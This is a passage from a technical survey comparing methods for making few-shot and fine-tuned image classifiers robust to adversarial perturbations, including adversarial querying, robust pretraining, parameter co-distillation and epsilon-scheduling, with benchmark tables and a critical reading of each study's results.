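In adversarial querying, each task has new classes and the type of attack stays the same. Other researchers keep the classes the same and treat each type of attack as a task. They want a classifier that can adjust to a new attack after seeing a few examples of it. This would help a station whose five species never change but whose attackers keep finding new methods, though it would not help the station learn five new species.

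An early example, *MetaAdvDet* (2019), trains a network to tell real images from adversarial ones. The support sets contain known attacks, the query sets simulate new ones, and the network learns to detect a new attack from a few examples. Peng and colleagues applied the idea to classification itself. They ran 30 attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, then used most of them as tasks for meta-learning. They say they are not trying to make few-shot classification more robust.

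Peng and colleagues' method scored up to 99.77% on MNIST and 92.98% on CIFAR-10 on their own combined measure of defence success, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.06 and 6.24 points respectively. These figures are not comparable with robust accuracies under PGD. Peng and colleagues made the adversarial images in advance by attacking an undefended ResNet-18, so the images do not target the defended network's weaknesses.

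Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues used the same approach for radio signals in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025). Their network identifies a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. The attacker cannot see this network, so it trains a substitute, computes a perturbation that fools the substitute, and adds it to the signal. Pairing five attack methods with eleven substitute architectures gave 55 combinations. Owfi and colleagues used 50 as meta-training tasks and kept five for the final test.

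The inner loop adapts the network to signals perturbed by one pair, and the outer loop lowers the loss on other signals perturbed by the same pair. Owfi and colleagues trained on one public dataset and tested on another with harder radio conditions, using the seven modulation types found in both. The table shows error rates, and its last column gives the number of labelled signals per class that each network needed to reach roughly the same accuracy.

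| Training on the first dataset | Error without adaptation | Error after fine-tuning on 10 signals per class | Signals needed per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 79.5% | over 200 |
| Standard pretraining | 79.6% | 63.8% | 57 |
| Robust pretraining | 66.0% | 58.0% | 27 |
| Meta-learning over attacks | 53.6% | 45.2% | 8 |

The untrained network had an error of 85.7%, the same as random guessing among seven types. Meta-learning over attacks had the lowest error in both settings and needed less than a third as many labelled signals as robust pretraining. Its initial training took longer, 610 seconds compared with 420, but fine-tuning was about five times faster. Aligning the features of the two datasets using unlabelled signals reduced its error further, to 39.1% with ten labelled signals per class.

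Every attack method used in the tests also appeared in training, because each method belongs to eleven pairs and only five pairs were set aside. The results show that the network coped with new combinations on a new dataset, but not that it would withstand a new kind of attack. An attacker with access to the network's gradients would also be more dangerous than one working through a substitute model.

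Clean classification can be one of the tasks. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy of a network on clean images and another on perturbed images of the same classes. They combine the copies' weights in a running average, and later in training both copies periodically restart from that average. The process resembles Reptile, but the average is the final classifier and is not adapted further.

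With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this classifier reached 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training reached 84.32% and 44.37%, and training one network on the sum of the clean and adversarial losses gave 87.34% and 40.06%. The advantage over adversarial training was smaller on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at 4/255, where the classifier reached 65.48% clean and 35.88% robust accuracy and adversarial training reached 64.02% and 34.96%.

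## Robust meta-learning against robust pretraining

A robust few-shot classifier can be trained with or without meta-learning, starting from a large labelled collection of base classes. Adversarial querying, a meta-learning method, divides the collection into small training tasks, called episodes, and attacks their query images. Robust pretraining runs ordinary adversarial training on all the base classes at once, then discards the old head and fits a new one to the field station's 25 photographs. Both methods use the same base images, so comparing them shows whether training on episodes helps. The first comparison favoured adversarial querying and most later ones favour robust pretraining, but the results depend heavily on how well researchers trained the baseline in each study.

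### The first comparison

Goldblum and colleagues gave both methods the same backbones and heads. For robust pretraining, they trained each backbone on all the base classes together with 7-step PGD, then fitted the head of the corresponding meta-learning method to each support set. These are the results on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Backbone and head | Querying, clean | Querying, robust | Pretraining, clean | Pretraining, robust |
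|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 33.45% | 23.07% | 32.79% | 18.03% |
| ProtoNet | 52.04% | 27.99% | 31.14% | 22.31% |
| R2-D2 | 57.87% | 31.52% | 39.13% | 25.33% |
| MetaOptNet | 60.71% | 28.08% | 50.23% | 22.45% |

Querying did better on both measures in every row. It also did better on 5-shot CIFAR-FS with the three methods tested there. With R2-D2, for example, its robust accuracy was 44.80%, against 33.33% for pretraining. Pretraining had the higher robust accuracy only with ProtoNet on 1-shot mini-ImageNet, at 18.06% against 17.69%. Both figures are below 20%, so this exception means little.

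The gap widened under a stronger attack, PGD with 20 random restarts, which lowered the robust accuracy of the pretrained R2-D2 from 25.33% to 19.75% but that of the version trained with querying by only about one point.

The clean accuracies give some reason for doubt, though. Compared with ordinary meta-training, R2-D2's accuracy was 15 points lower with querying and 34 points lower with robust pretraining. Goldblum and colleagues combined common settings for PGD training with settings from earlier meta-learning papers, without searching for better ones. These settings may have suited episodic training better than ordinary training.

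### Weight averaging and the calibrated centroid

Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer*, got the opposite result. They kept ordinary adversarial training on the base classes but added weight averaging and a new kind of head.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the backbone, θ′, and moves it slightly towards the current weights θ after every training step:

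θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ.

Training continues to update θ, and the averaged copy becomes the backbone for new tasks. With 64 images per batch, one pass over the 38,400 base images of mini-ImageNet takes 600 steps, so the average mostly reflects the last few passes. Averaging smooths out the changes that individual batches cause.

The new head, the calibrated nearest centroid, addresses a weakness of ProtoNet's class averages. If the station's only photograph of a species is unusual, its features are a poor guide to the species. The average features of a base class come from hundreds of images and are much more stable. For a support image with features z, the head therefore finds the m base classes whose averages μᵢ are nearest to z, and computes

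μ = (z + Σ μᵢ) / (m + 1).

With several support images, it computes one such centroid for each and averages them. A query image goes to the class whose centroid makes the smallest angle with the image's features. Before these steps, the head takes the square root of every feature, which brings their distribution closer to a bell curve.

Suppose there are only two features and m = 2. A heron photograph has features (8, 2), and its two nearest base classes have averages (6, 5) and (7, 5). A tern photograph has features (3, 8), and its nearest base classes have averages (1, 9) and (2, 10). The centroids are then

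- heron: ((8 + 6 + 7)/3, (2 + 5 + 5)/3) = (7, 4)
- tern: ((3 + 1 + 2)/3, (8 + 9 + 10)/3) = (2, 9)

A second heron photograph has features (6, 6). Its cosine similarity is 0.86 with the original heron photograph and 0.91 with the tern photograph, so without calibration the classifier would label it a tern. With the calibrated centroids, the similarities are 0.96 for heron and 0.84 for tern, so the classifier correctly labels it a heron.

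The numbers are chosen to make calibration work. Misleading nearest base classes would have pulled the centroid in the wrong direction. With m = 2, two thirds of every centroid come from other species, however many photographs the station collects. The method therefore makes most sense when there are very few examples.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash froze the backbone and used only clean support images. Training the last block of a ResNet-18 along with the linear head lowered robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet from 30.6% to 28.33%, and training one more block lowered it to 25.72%.

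### Results with six backbones

The table shows clean and then robust accuracy on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet, again under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Both pretraining columns use weight averaging.

| Backbone | Querying | Pretraining, linear head | Pretraining, centroid head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.32 / 32.18% | 61.35 / 30.63% | 61.30 / 33.41% |
| ResNet-12 | 69.69 / 35.55% | 65.83 / 35.29% | 66.48 / 38.83% |
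| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.11 / 33.62% | 62.93 / 30.52% | 63.60 / 36.06% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41 / 33.62% | 72.11 / 32.29% | 70.13 / 35.40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.65 / 17.77% | 57.45 / 27.89% | 58.59 / 32.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.97 / 16.69% | 59.84 / 27.11% | 60.92 / 33.87% |

Robust pretraining with the centroid head had the highest robust accuracy on every backbone. On the ResNets and WideResNets, however, it led querying by only 1.2 to 3.3 points, and with a linear head it was slightly behind. (Querying has exactly the same robust accuracy on the two WideResNets, which may be a copying error.)

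The large gaps are on the DenseNets, where querying did worse than a constant answer. This looks more like failed training than a limit of the method. Still, Subramanya and Pirsiavash report difficulty scaling up meta-learning combined with adversarial training, and a method that fails on some architectures is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use those architectures.

With one example per class, querying had higher robust accuracy than the centroid head in one case, on a WideResNet-28-10, where it reached 23.81% against 22.91%. That difference is within the margins of error, and the centroid head was 9 points more accurate on clean images. No method exceeded 26% robust accuracy on any of the six backbones in the 1-shot setting.

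Robust pretraining saved little time compared with querying. Training a WideResNet-28-10 on four graphics cards took 1.7 hours per epoch with querying and 0.36 hours with pretraining. But querying needed 60 epochs and pretraining needed 250, so querying took about 100 hours in total and pretraining about 90.

The centroid head did especially well on CUB, where the base classes and the new classes are all birds. With a ResNet-18 and five examples per class, it reached 44.33% robust accuracy, compared with 37.10% for querying and 37.06% for a linear head on the same pretrained backbone. The whole gain came from the centroid head, probably because the nearest base classes looked much like the new ones. A station with a labelled collection of other species would be in the same position. On tieredImageNet, a larger subset of ImageNet with 351 base classes, the centroid head scored 44.64% and querying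 43.73%, a difference within the margins of error.

Robust pretraining beat R-MAML even with a linear head. Subramanya and Pirsiavash repeated Wang and colleagues' 1-shot mini-ImageNet test, which uses 10-step PGD at 2/255. With a four-layer network, robust pretraining reached 28.76% robust accuracy with a linear head and 30.77% with the centroid head, against 26.81% for the best version of R-MAML. With a ResNet-18, it reached 29.30% with the linear head and 35.59% with the centroid head, against 21.47% for the best version of R-MAML.

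Ordinary adversarial training is also easy to replace with another defence. In *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, a longer account of the same work, Subramanya and Pirsiavash used interval bound propagation. This method calculates how far any allowed perturbation could move the network's outputs, which gives a minimum robust accuracy that no stronger attack can lower. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS at 8/255, that minimum was 23.25%, only just above the score from always giving the same answer.

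### Weight averaging and tuning

In the main comparison, the pretrained backbones had weight averaging and querying did not. If averaging also helped querying, the reversal might disappear. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested this in their supplement. Together with their ablation, it gives the following robust accuracies for a ResNet-18 on 5-shot mini-ImageNet:

| | Querying | Pretraining, linear head | Pretraining, centroid head |
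|---|---|---|---|
| Without weight averaging | 32.18% | 27.96% | 30.42% |
| With weight averaging | 31.37% | 30.63% | 33.41% |

Querying beats the centroid head by 1.8 points without averaging, but the centroid head leads by 2.0 points when both use averaging. Averaging did not help querying, so leaving it out in the main comparison did not put querying at a disadvantage. But pretraining needed both additions, each worth about 3 points, to get ahead. The margins of error, about half a point per figure, cover only the choice of test tasks, so a second training run could give somewhat different results.

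The ablation also shows that a head can raise clean accuracy while reducing robustness. Distribution calibration, the earlier method that inspired the centroid head, generates many artificial feature vectors for each new class and trains a classifier on them. With one example per class and no weight averaging, it raised clean accuracy from 41.40% to 43.72% compared with a linear head. With five examples, it cut robust accuracy from 27.96% to 13.97%. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the classifier adapts too closely to the artificial features, which all represent clean images.

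Tuning may have slightly favoured the centroid head. Subramanya and Pirsiavash chose m = 2 after comparing several values on test tasks, which tends to make the chosen setting look a little better than it is. They followed the original guidelines for querying and, on CUB, reported their best implementation.

Their querying baseline also looks weak on CIFAR-FS. With a ResNet-18, it reached 34.24% robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks, compared with 39.13% for the centroid head. Goldblum and colleagues reported 44.80% for querying with R2-D2, so the reversal on CIFAR-FS does not hold against that figure, although the backbones differ.

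### Stronger robust pretraining

A third group found a much larger advantage for pretraining. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, trained on all the base classes at once and classified new images with ProtoNet's class averages. They added three components to ordinary adversarial training:

- An extra classifier learns to tell from the features whether an image is clean or perturbed.
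- The loss gives more weight to images that the attack fools in few steps or whose loss rises most.
- A small network, the purifier, learns to turn the features of a perturbed image back into those of the clean original. It remains in use after training, and the test attacks target it along with the backbone.

With a ResNet-12 on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, this method reached 64.60% clean accuracy and 50.71% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Querying reached 64.47% and 30.80%, and R-MAML reached 62.75% and 45.78%. Plain adversarial training followed by the same kind of head, without the additions, kept most of the lead over querying in robust accuracy, at 47.41%, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 60.65%.

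That baseline can be set beside the earlier studies. MetaOptNet normally uses a ResNet-12 as well, and all three studies tested 5-shot mini-ImageNet with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Study | Querying, clean | Querying, robust | Pretraining, clean | Pretraining, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues, MetaOptNet | 60.71% | 28.08% | 50.23% | 22.45% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash, linear head | 69.69% | 35.55% | 65.83% | 35.29% |
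| Dong and colleagues, without additions | 64.47% | 30.80% | 60.65% | 47.41% |

Between the studies, robust accuracy varies by 7 points for querying and by 25 for robust pretraining. The first study's conclusion therefore reflects its particular pretrained models more than pretraining in general. The heads, training lengths and other settings all differ, and it is unclear which of them accounts for the 12-point difference between the last two rows.

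### A matched comparison

*Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a controlled test. It compared a learner trained on episodes, inspired by adversarial querying, with one trained to recognise all the base classes. Both used a loss like that of TRADES. According to the supplement, both also used the same sampled images, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and each new task got a logistic-regression head.

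They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255 instead of PGD. These are the results on CIFAR-FS:

| Backbone | Training | 1-shot, clean | 1-shot, robust | 5-shot, clean | 5-shot, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Episodes | 49.97% | 30.88% | 68.57% | 45.65% |
| ResNet-18 | All base classes | 47.37% | 32.17% | 66.15% | 48.81% |
| ResNet-34 | Episodes | 52.19% | 34.03% | 72.44% | 49.85% |
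| ResNet-34 | All base classes | 50.07% | 36.71% | 69.92% | 53.61% |

Training on episodes gave 2 to 3 points more clean accuracy in every setting, while training on all the base classes gave 1 to 4 points more robust accuracy. These differences are far smaller than the 17-point gap between querying and plain robust pretraining in the 2022 study. The all-class learner may have been at a slight disadvantage because each of its batches was drawn from only five classes.

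Training on all the classes may make a network more robust because each class keeps the same label. Subramanya and Pirsiavash point out that in episodes the label of a class changes from one task to the next, so the network never learns a stable meaning for it. This argument applies to MAML, but less to ProtoNet, whose distances do not depend on how the classes are numbered. The number of classes may matter more. In a 5-way episode, the attacker can push an image towards only four wrong classes, while in training on 64 base classes it can choose among 63, so the network has to learn to resist many more possible attacks.

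The 2024 paper also adds AutoAttack results for earlier methods, including one labelled ST, evidently the simple transfer method of Subramanya and Pirsiavash. All the models are ResNet-12s, and the tasks are 5-shot:

| Method | mini-ImageNet, clean | mini-ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 64.47% | 25.72% | 65.78% | 41.56% |
| R-MAML | 62.75% | 36.12% | 65.61% | 27.77% |
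| Simple transfer | 61.65% | 45.23% | 64.44% | 43.19% |
| 2022 method of Dong and colleagues | 64.60% | 47.59% | 66.99% | 50.91% |
| Both kinds of training combined | 68.79% | 50.52% | 74.83% | 58.76% |

Robust pretraining still leads on mini-ImageNet under AutoAttack, but on CIFAR-FS simple transfer is only 1.6 points more robust than querying. Under PGD, simple transfer scored 47.85% on mini-ImageNet in the same rerun, compared with 38.83% in the original paper. The plain baseline from 2022 scored a similar 47.41%, so the high scores are probably due more to this group's training or testing set-up than to the choice of head.

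The last row of the table is the 2024 paper's own method, which trains one network on episodes and another on all the base classes. After every step, it updates a third set of weights:

θ_u ← 0.99 θ_u + 0.01 (½ θ_episodes + ½ θ_classes).

From epoch 40 of 50, the algorithm also copies the averaged weights back into both networks every ten steps, which stops them from drifting apart. Only the averaged network is used after training.

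Combining two networks of the same kind worked less well. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, two episodic learners reached 46.33% robust accuracy and two all-class learners 51.17%, compared with 58.76% for one of each. Networks thus seem to learn somewhat different things from the two kinds of training. Besides averaging, the full result depends on two additions that choose better starting points for the attacks and slow down whichever network is ahead. Without them, the mixed pair reached 68.12% clean and 53.07% robust accuracy.

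The combination also took longer to train, at 16.9 hours on mini-ImageNet compared with 15.6 for R-MAML and 10.7 for the 2022 method. Using one-step attacks cut its training time to 5.3 hours and lowered its 5-shot robust accuracy only slightly, from 50.52% to 50.35%.

### Base classes from another dataset

All the results so far draw the base and new classes from the same dataset, a practice that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found to inflate clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on another. These are 5-shot results with a ResNet-12 under AutoAttack, presumably at 8/255 as in their other tests:

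| Method | mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS, clean | Robust | CIFAR-FS to mini-ImageNet, clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 61.05% | 30.97% | 56.90% | 14.20% |
| 2022 method of Dong and colleagues | 60.86% | 42.03% | 50.73% | 30.17% |
| Both kinds of training combined | 64.13% | 50.26% | 56.04% | 34.96% |

Every method's robust accuracy was 8 to 17 points lower than when it was trained on the target's own base classes. The 2022 pretraining method had higher robust accuracy than querying, by 11 points in one direction and 16 in the other. On clean images, the two methods' accuracy was about the same in the first direction, and querying was 6 points better in the second. After training on CIFAR-FS, querying had lower robust accuracy on mini-ImageNet than always giving the same answer would.

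Since both datasets contain everyday photographs, a station with thermal cameras could lose considerably more robustness than these figures suggest.

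## Robust fine-tuning from ordinary pretrained weights

The robust backbones in the previous comparisons were trained on adversarial examples throughout pretraining, but few of the backbones that the field station could download were. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) points out that robust pretraining takes a lot of compute and that nearly all widely used public models were pretrained without it. The station can fine-tune one of these models on ordinary photographs and accept whatever robustness results, or fine-tune it on perturbed photographs to try to add the missing robustness.

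### Non-robust features from ImageNet

*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) compared standard fine-tuning with training from scratch on several datasets and backbones. It found that the fine-tuned networks were less robust to adversarial attacks, although pretraining is known to improve clean accuracy. The paper attributes the difference to non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label of a clean image but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

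A small model, based on one in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025), shows how such features make a classifier both accurate and fragile. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each image have 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0.0233y and standard deviation 1. A single feature predicts the label correctly 50.9% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.0466 against the label, less than a twentieth of its standard deviation, reverses the mean and cuts accuracy to 1%.

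A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned many patterns of this kind, and standard fine-tuning does not remove those that also help on the new task. It is less certain how much this reduces robustness. With a ResNet-18, fine-tuned networks were clearly less robust than those trained from scratch under 10-step PGD, but AutoAttack narrowed the gap on most datasets and reversed it on a flower dataset. Part of the gap may therefore come from PGD working less well on the networks trained from scratch. The paper also gives the perturbation size as 0.5 without a scale, so its accuracies cannot be compared with those at 4/255 or 8/255.

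Whether a backbone's vulnerability to attack carries over to new tasks also depends on which weights the user trains. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested eight ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, one with labels and seven without. They measured the share of its accuracy that each network lost under attack, both on ImageNet and on other image datasets. For attacks that computed a separate perturbation for each image, the networks that lost the most on ImageNet generally also lost the most on the other datasets after linear probing, with a rank correlation of 0.79. After fine-tuning of all the weights, the correlation was 0.12.

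The ranking could even reverse. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, a network pretrained with SwAV, a clustering method, had the lowest accuracy of the eight networks with a frozen backbone (19.4%) and the highest after full fine-tuning (79.9%). The network pretrained with labels dropped from first place (42.8%) to last (62.3%).

The low correlation means that robustness on ImageNet no longer predicts which fine-tuned network will be the most robust. The fine-tuned networks were still vulnerable, losing 49% of their accuracy on average under per-image attacks, compared with 60% after linear probing. Çağatan and colleagues also tested universal perturbations, where the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image. Under these attacks the correlation stayed high, at 0.83 after linear probing and 0.88 after fine-tuning. Eight networks is a small sample for estimating a correlation, but the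 contrast with per-image attacks is large. An attacker who could tamper with the station's camera once, but not with each photograph, would need a universal perturbation.

### Robustness during standard fine-tuning

Most studies attack a network only after training has finished. Li and colleagues attacked theirs throughout, every 50 steps at first and less often later. They started from a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and adapted it in seven ways. Two were full fine-tuning and linear probing. The other five were parameter-efficient:

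- BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs.
- LoRA works here in the attention layers, which relate different parts of an image to one another.
- Adapter inserts small trainable layers, and Compacter is a more compressed version of it.
- (IA)³ learns factors that rescale the network's internal activations.

The attack was 15-step PGD at 1/255, and the datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB, Stanford Dogs (dog breeds) and Caltech-256 (everyday objects). On Caltech-256, four of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

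Robust accuracy rises early in fine-tuning partly because it cannot exceed clean accuracy, which starts near zero because the new head's weights are random. The later fall is more informative about fine-tuning. Li and colleagues attribute it to the network gaining its last points of clean accuracy from non-robust features of the new dataset. Stopping early would preserve some robustness, but 25% robust accuracy against perturbations of 1/255 is little protection when the usual test allows perturbations eight times as large.

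To compare the methods, they kept only the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both clean and robust accuracy. These form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it is larger when a method offers better combinations of the two:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
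| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones, because they argue that complex tasks need changes in information-rich layers such as attention. The table only weakly supports the second half of that advice. Compacter beats BitFit by just 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, while LoRA and Adapter, which also work in or around the attention layers, score below BitFit on every dataset. According to the abstract, Compacter is 57.5% above the average method on Caltech-256, but in the table its lead there is 24%, and 57.5% is its lead on Dogs. BitFit is the best or nearly the best method on all five datasets,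 so it is the obvious first choice for a user who wants to lose as little robustness as possible without adversarial training.

Their theory does not explain the ranking either. In the small model above, with d features and k weights changed by fine-tuning, they calculate that 99% accuracy requires features with a mean of at least

η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d).

On this account, changing more weights lets a classifier rely on weaker and so more fragile features. But the calculation assumes that the k changed weights act on k new, independent features, when they act on features the classifier already uses. Full fine-tuning in the set-up doubles every weight, which doesn't change any of the classifier's answers.

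The sixth dataset, DomainNet, tested robustness to changes of style rather than to attacks. It contains the same objects in several styles, such as photographs, clip art and quick drawings, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one style and tested on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, without the steep fall seen under attack. Full fine-tuning did best, with an average peak of 73%, and linear probing did worst, with 61%. A method that works well across styles can therefore still do poorly under attack.

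### An evaluation with unreliable attacks

A more recent comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026), is of little use for choosing a starting point. John and Behmanush fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNet-V2 on four image datasets and attacked them with random noise, FGSM and PGD, at perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.5. They included no network trained from scratch, so the study cannot show what pretraining contributed. For each attack, they report only the lowest and highest accuracy across all perturbation sizes.

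Those figures also suggest that something went wrong in the tests, so the ranking of architectures that John and Behmanush draw from them is not safe to use. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation size of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do much better than guessing. Yet the MobileNet's accuracy on MNIST never fell below 69.62% under PGD, while FGSM, normally the weaker attack, brought it down to 10.22%. The smallest perturbation, 0.001, is about a quarter of one brightness step and should hardly matter. Yet the ResNet, which classified 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, never exceeded 51.15% with random noise. The DenseNet's results under noise and under FGSM are identical on two datasets.

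### Delayed learning under attack

Standard fine-tuning does not produce robustness. An alternative is to run adversarial training on the new task from the first epoch. Ngnawé and colleagues tried this with two ordinary pretrained transformers, a ViT and a Swin, on five datasets: CUB, Dogs, Caltech-256, Cars (196 car models) and Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). They fine-tuned all the weights for 50 epochs.

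Robust fine-tuning with perturbations as small as 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points compared with standard fine-tuning, and training at 4/255 lowered it by at least 10 points in every case. On the hardest combinations, clean accuracy ended below 5%. Ngnawé and colleagues call this suboptimal transfer because the network loses much of the advantage that pretraining should have given it. Accuracy fell most on datasets with very similar classes, such as Aircraft.

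Under standard fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. Under attack at 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Cars and past epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, and the correlation between the delay and the loss in accuracy was above 0.9.

In a 50-epoch run, a network that starts learning at epoch 30 has only 20 epochs left, so the delay could directly reduce final performance. The two could also share a cause, since anything that makes a task hard to learn under attack would both delay learning and reduce final performance. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether other factors contribute. A much longer run would help distinguish the two explanations.

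They attribute the delay to a conflict near ordinary pretrained weights, where changes that lower the loss on clean images tend to raise it on perturbed ones. Adversarial training therefore cannot simply follow the path of standard fine-tuning. With a Swin on Cars at 4/255, the adversarial loss barely moved for the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss was almost equal to it. One would expect such a small difference if the network gave nearly the same output for every image, much like the small networks of Mądry and colleagues that ended up predicting a single class. *LORE*, by Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, likewise reports that adversarial fine-tuning of image encoders is often unstable early on and reduces clean accuracy.

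### Epsilon-scheduling

If early attacks block learning of the task, the network could learn the task first and meet the attacks later. Epsilon-scheduling does this by changing the perturbation size used in training from one epoch to the next. For a target size ε_g and a run of 50 epochs, it has three phases:

1. Until epoch T₁ = 12, train on clean images, as in standard fine-tuning.
2. From epoch 12 to epoch T₂ = 37, raise the perturbation size in a straight line from zero to ε_g.
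3. From epoch 37 to the end, train at ε_g.

In the second phase, the perturbation size at epoch t is

ε(t) = ε_g · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁).

With a target of 4/255, the attack size is therefore (8/25) · 4/255 = 1.28/255 at epoch 20 and 2.88/255 at epoch 30.

Ngnawé and colleagues took both turning points from their hardest case, the Swin on Aircraft. Its validation accuracy reached 90% of its final value at epoch 11, and the average delay under constant attack lasted until about epoch 37. They used the same turning points for every backbone and dataset. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for constant attacks and reused them for the schedule, so the tuning, if anything, favoured constant attacks.

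In these runs, the first phase gave the network high clean accuracy and no robustness. As the perturbations grew, robust accuracy rose while clean accuracy stayed surprisingly stable. On Cars, training with constant attacks and training with the schedule ended with similar adversarial loss, but the schedule gave a much lower clean loss.

### Expected robustness

Epsilon-scheduling often changes clean and robust accuracy by very different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. To combine them, Ngnawé and colleagues define expected robustness as the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target:

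(1/ε_g) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_g,

where Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at size ε. In practice they measure accuracy at every multiple of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. Suppose two bird classifiers have these accuracies:

| Perturbation size | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 68% | 55% | 42% | 30% |
| Classifier B | 60% | 53% | 46% | 39% | 32% |

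The two end points get half weight because each borders only one interval. The expected robustness is (40 + 68 + 55 + 42 + 15)/4 = 55% for A and (30 + 53 + 46 + 39 + 16)/4 = 46% for B. B has higher robust accuracy at 4/255, but A does better at every smaller size.

This summarises in one number the robustness curves that *Adversarial Robustness Curves* proposed plotting. But the average gives equal weight to every perturbation size up to the limit, as if all were equally likely. An attacker who wants the classifier to fail has no reason to use a perturbation smaller than the limit, and B is the better choice against such an attacker. Expected robustness suits a station that is likely to receive mostly clean images and some weak or clumsy attacks. A method that raises only clean accuracy will also score better on it, because clean accuracy counts directly towards the score.

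### Gains and costs at 4/255

The main experiments covered six ordinary backbones. Four came from pretraining on labelled ImageNet images: the ViT, the Swin, a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, which is a newer convolutional network. The other two were CLIP models, whose pretraining matches images with text. The tests used AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, with 10 steps. In this selection of results at 4/255, "constant" means attacks at full strength from the first epoch:

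| Backbone and dataset | Constant, clean | Constant, robust | Constant, expected | Scheduled, clean | Scheduled, robust | Scheduled, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT, Aircraft | 5.00% | 3.30% | 4.16% | 69.80% | 33.90% | 52.79% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.80% | 1.60% | 2.23% | 90.90% | 74.10% | 84.33% |
| Swin, Cars | 60.20% | 29.70% | 44.74% | 84.70% | 43.20% | 66.41% |
| Swin, CUB | 72.25% | 41.87% | 57.55% | 82.29% | 41.61% | 63.82% |
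| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 67.47% | 40.02% | 53.74% | 76.55% | 34.74% | 55.67% |
| ViT, Dogs | 56.40% | 19.97% | 36.93% | 70.69% | 15.69% | 41.62% |

The schedule produced the largest gains where constant attacks had stopped the network from learning at all. On Aircraft, the CLIP ViT rose from 5.0% clean and 3.3% robust accuracy to 69.8% and 33.9%. Where constant attacks already worked, the schedule raised one kind of accuracy and lowered the other. On Dogs, the ViT gained 14 points of clean accuracy and lost 4 points of robust accuracy.

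The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, but it lowered robust accuracy in nine. All nine are on Caltech-256, CUB or Dogs, and the largest loss is 5.3 points. Averages over the six backbones hide these losses. On Dogs, average robust accuracy rose from 18.8% to 21.5%, but only because the two CLIP models had failed under constant attacks. For the other four backbones, the average fell from 24.6% to 20.6%. On Caltech-256, the average for those four also fell, from 50.1% to 48.6%.

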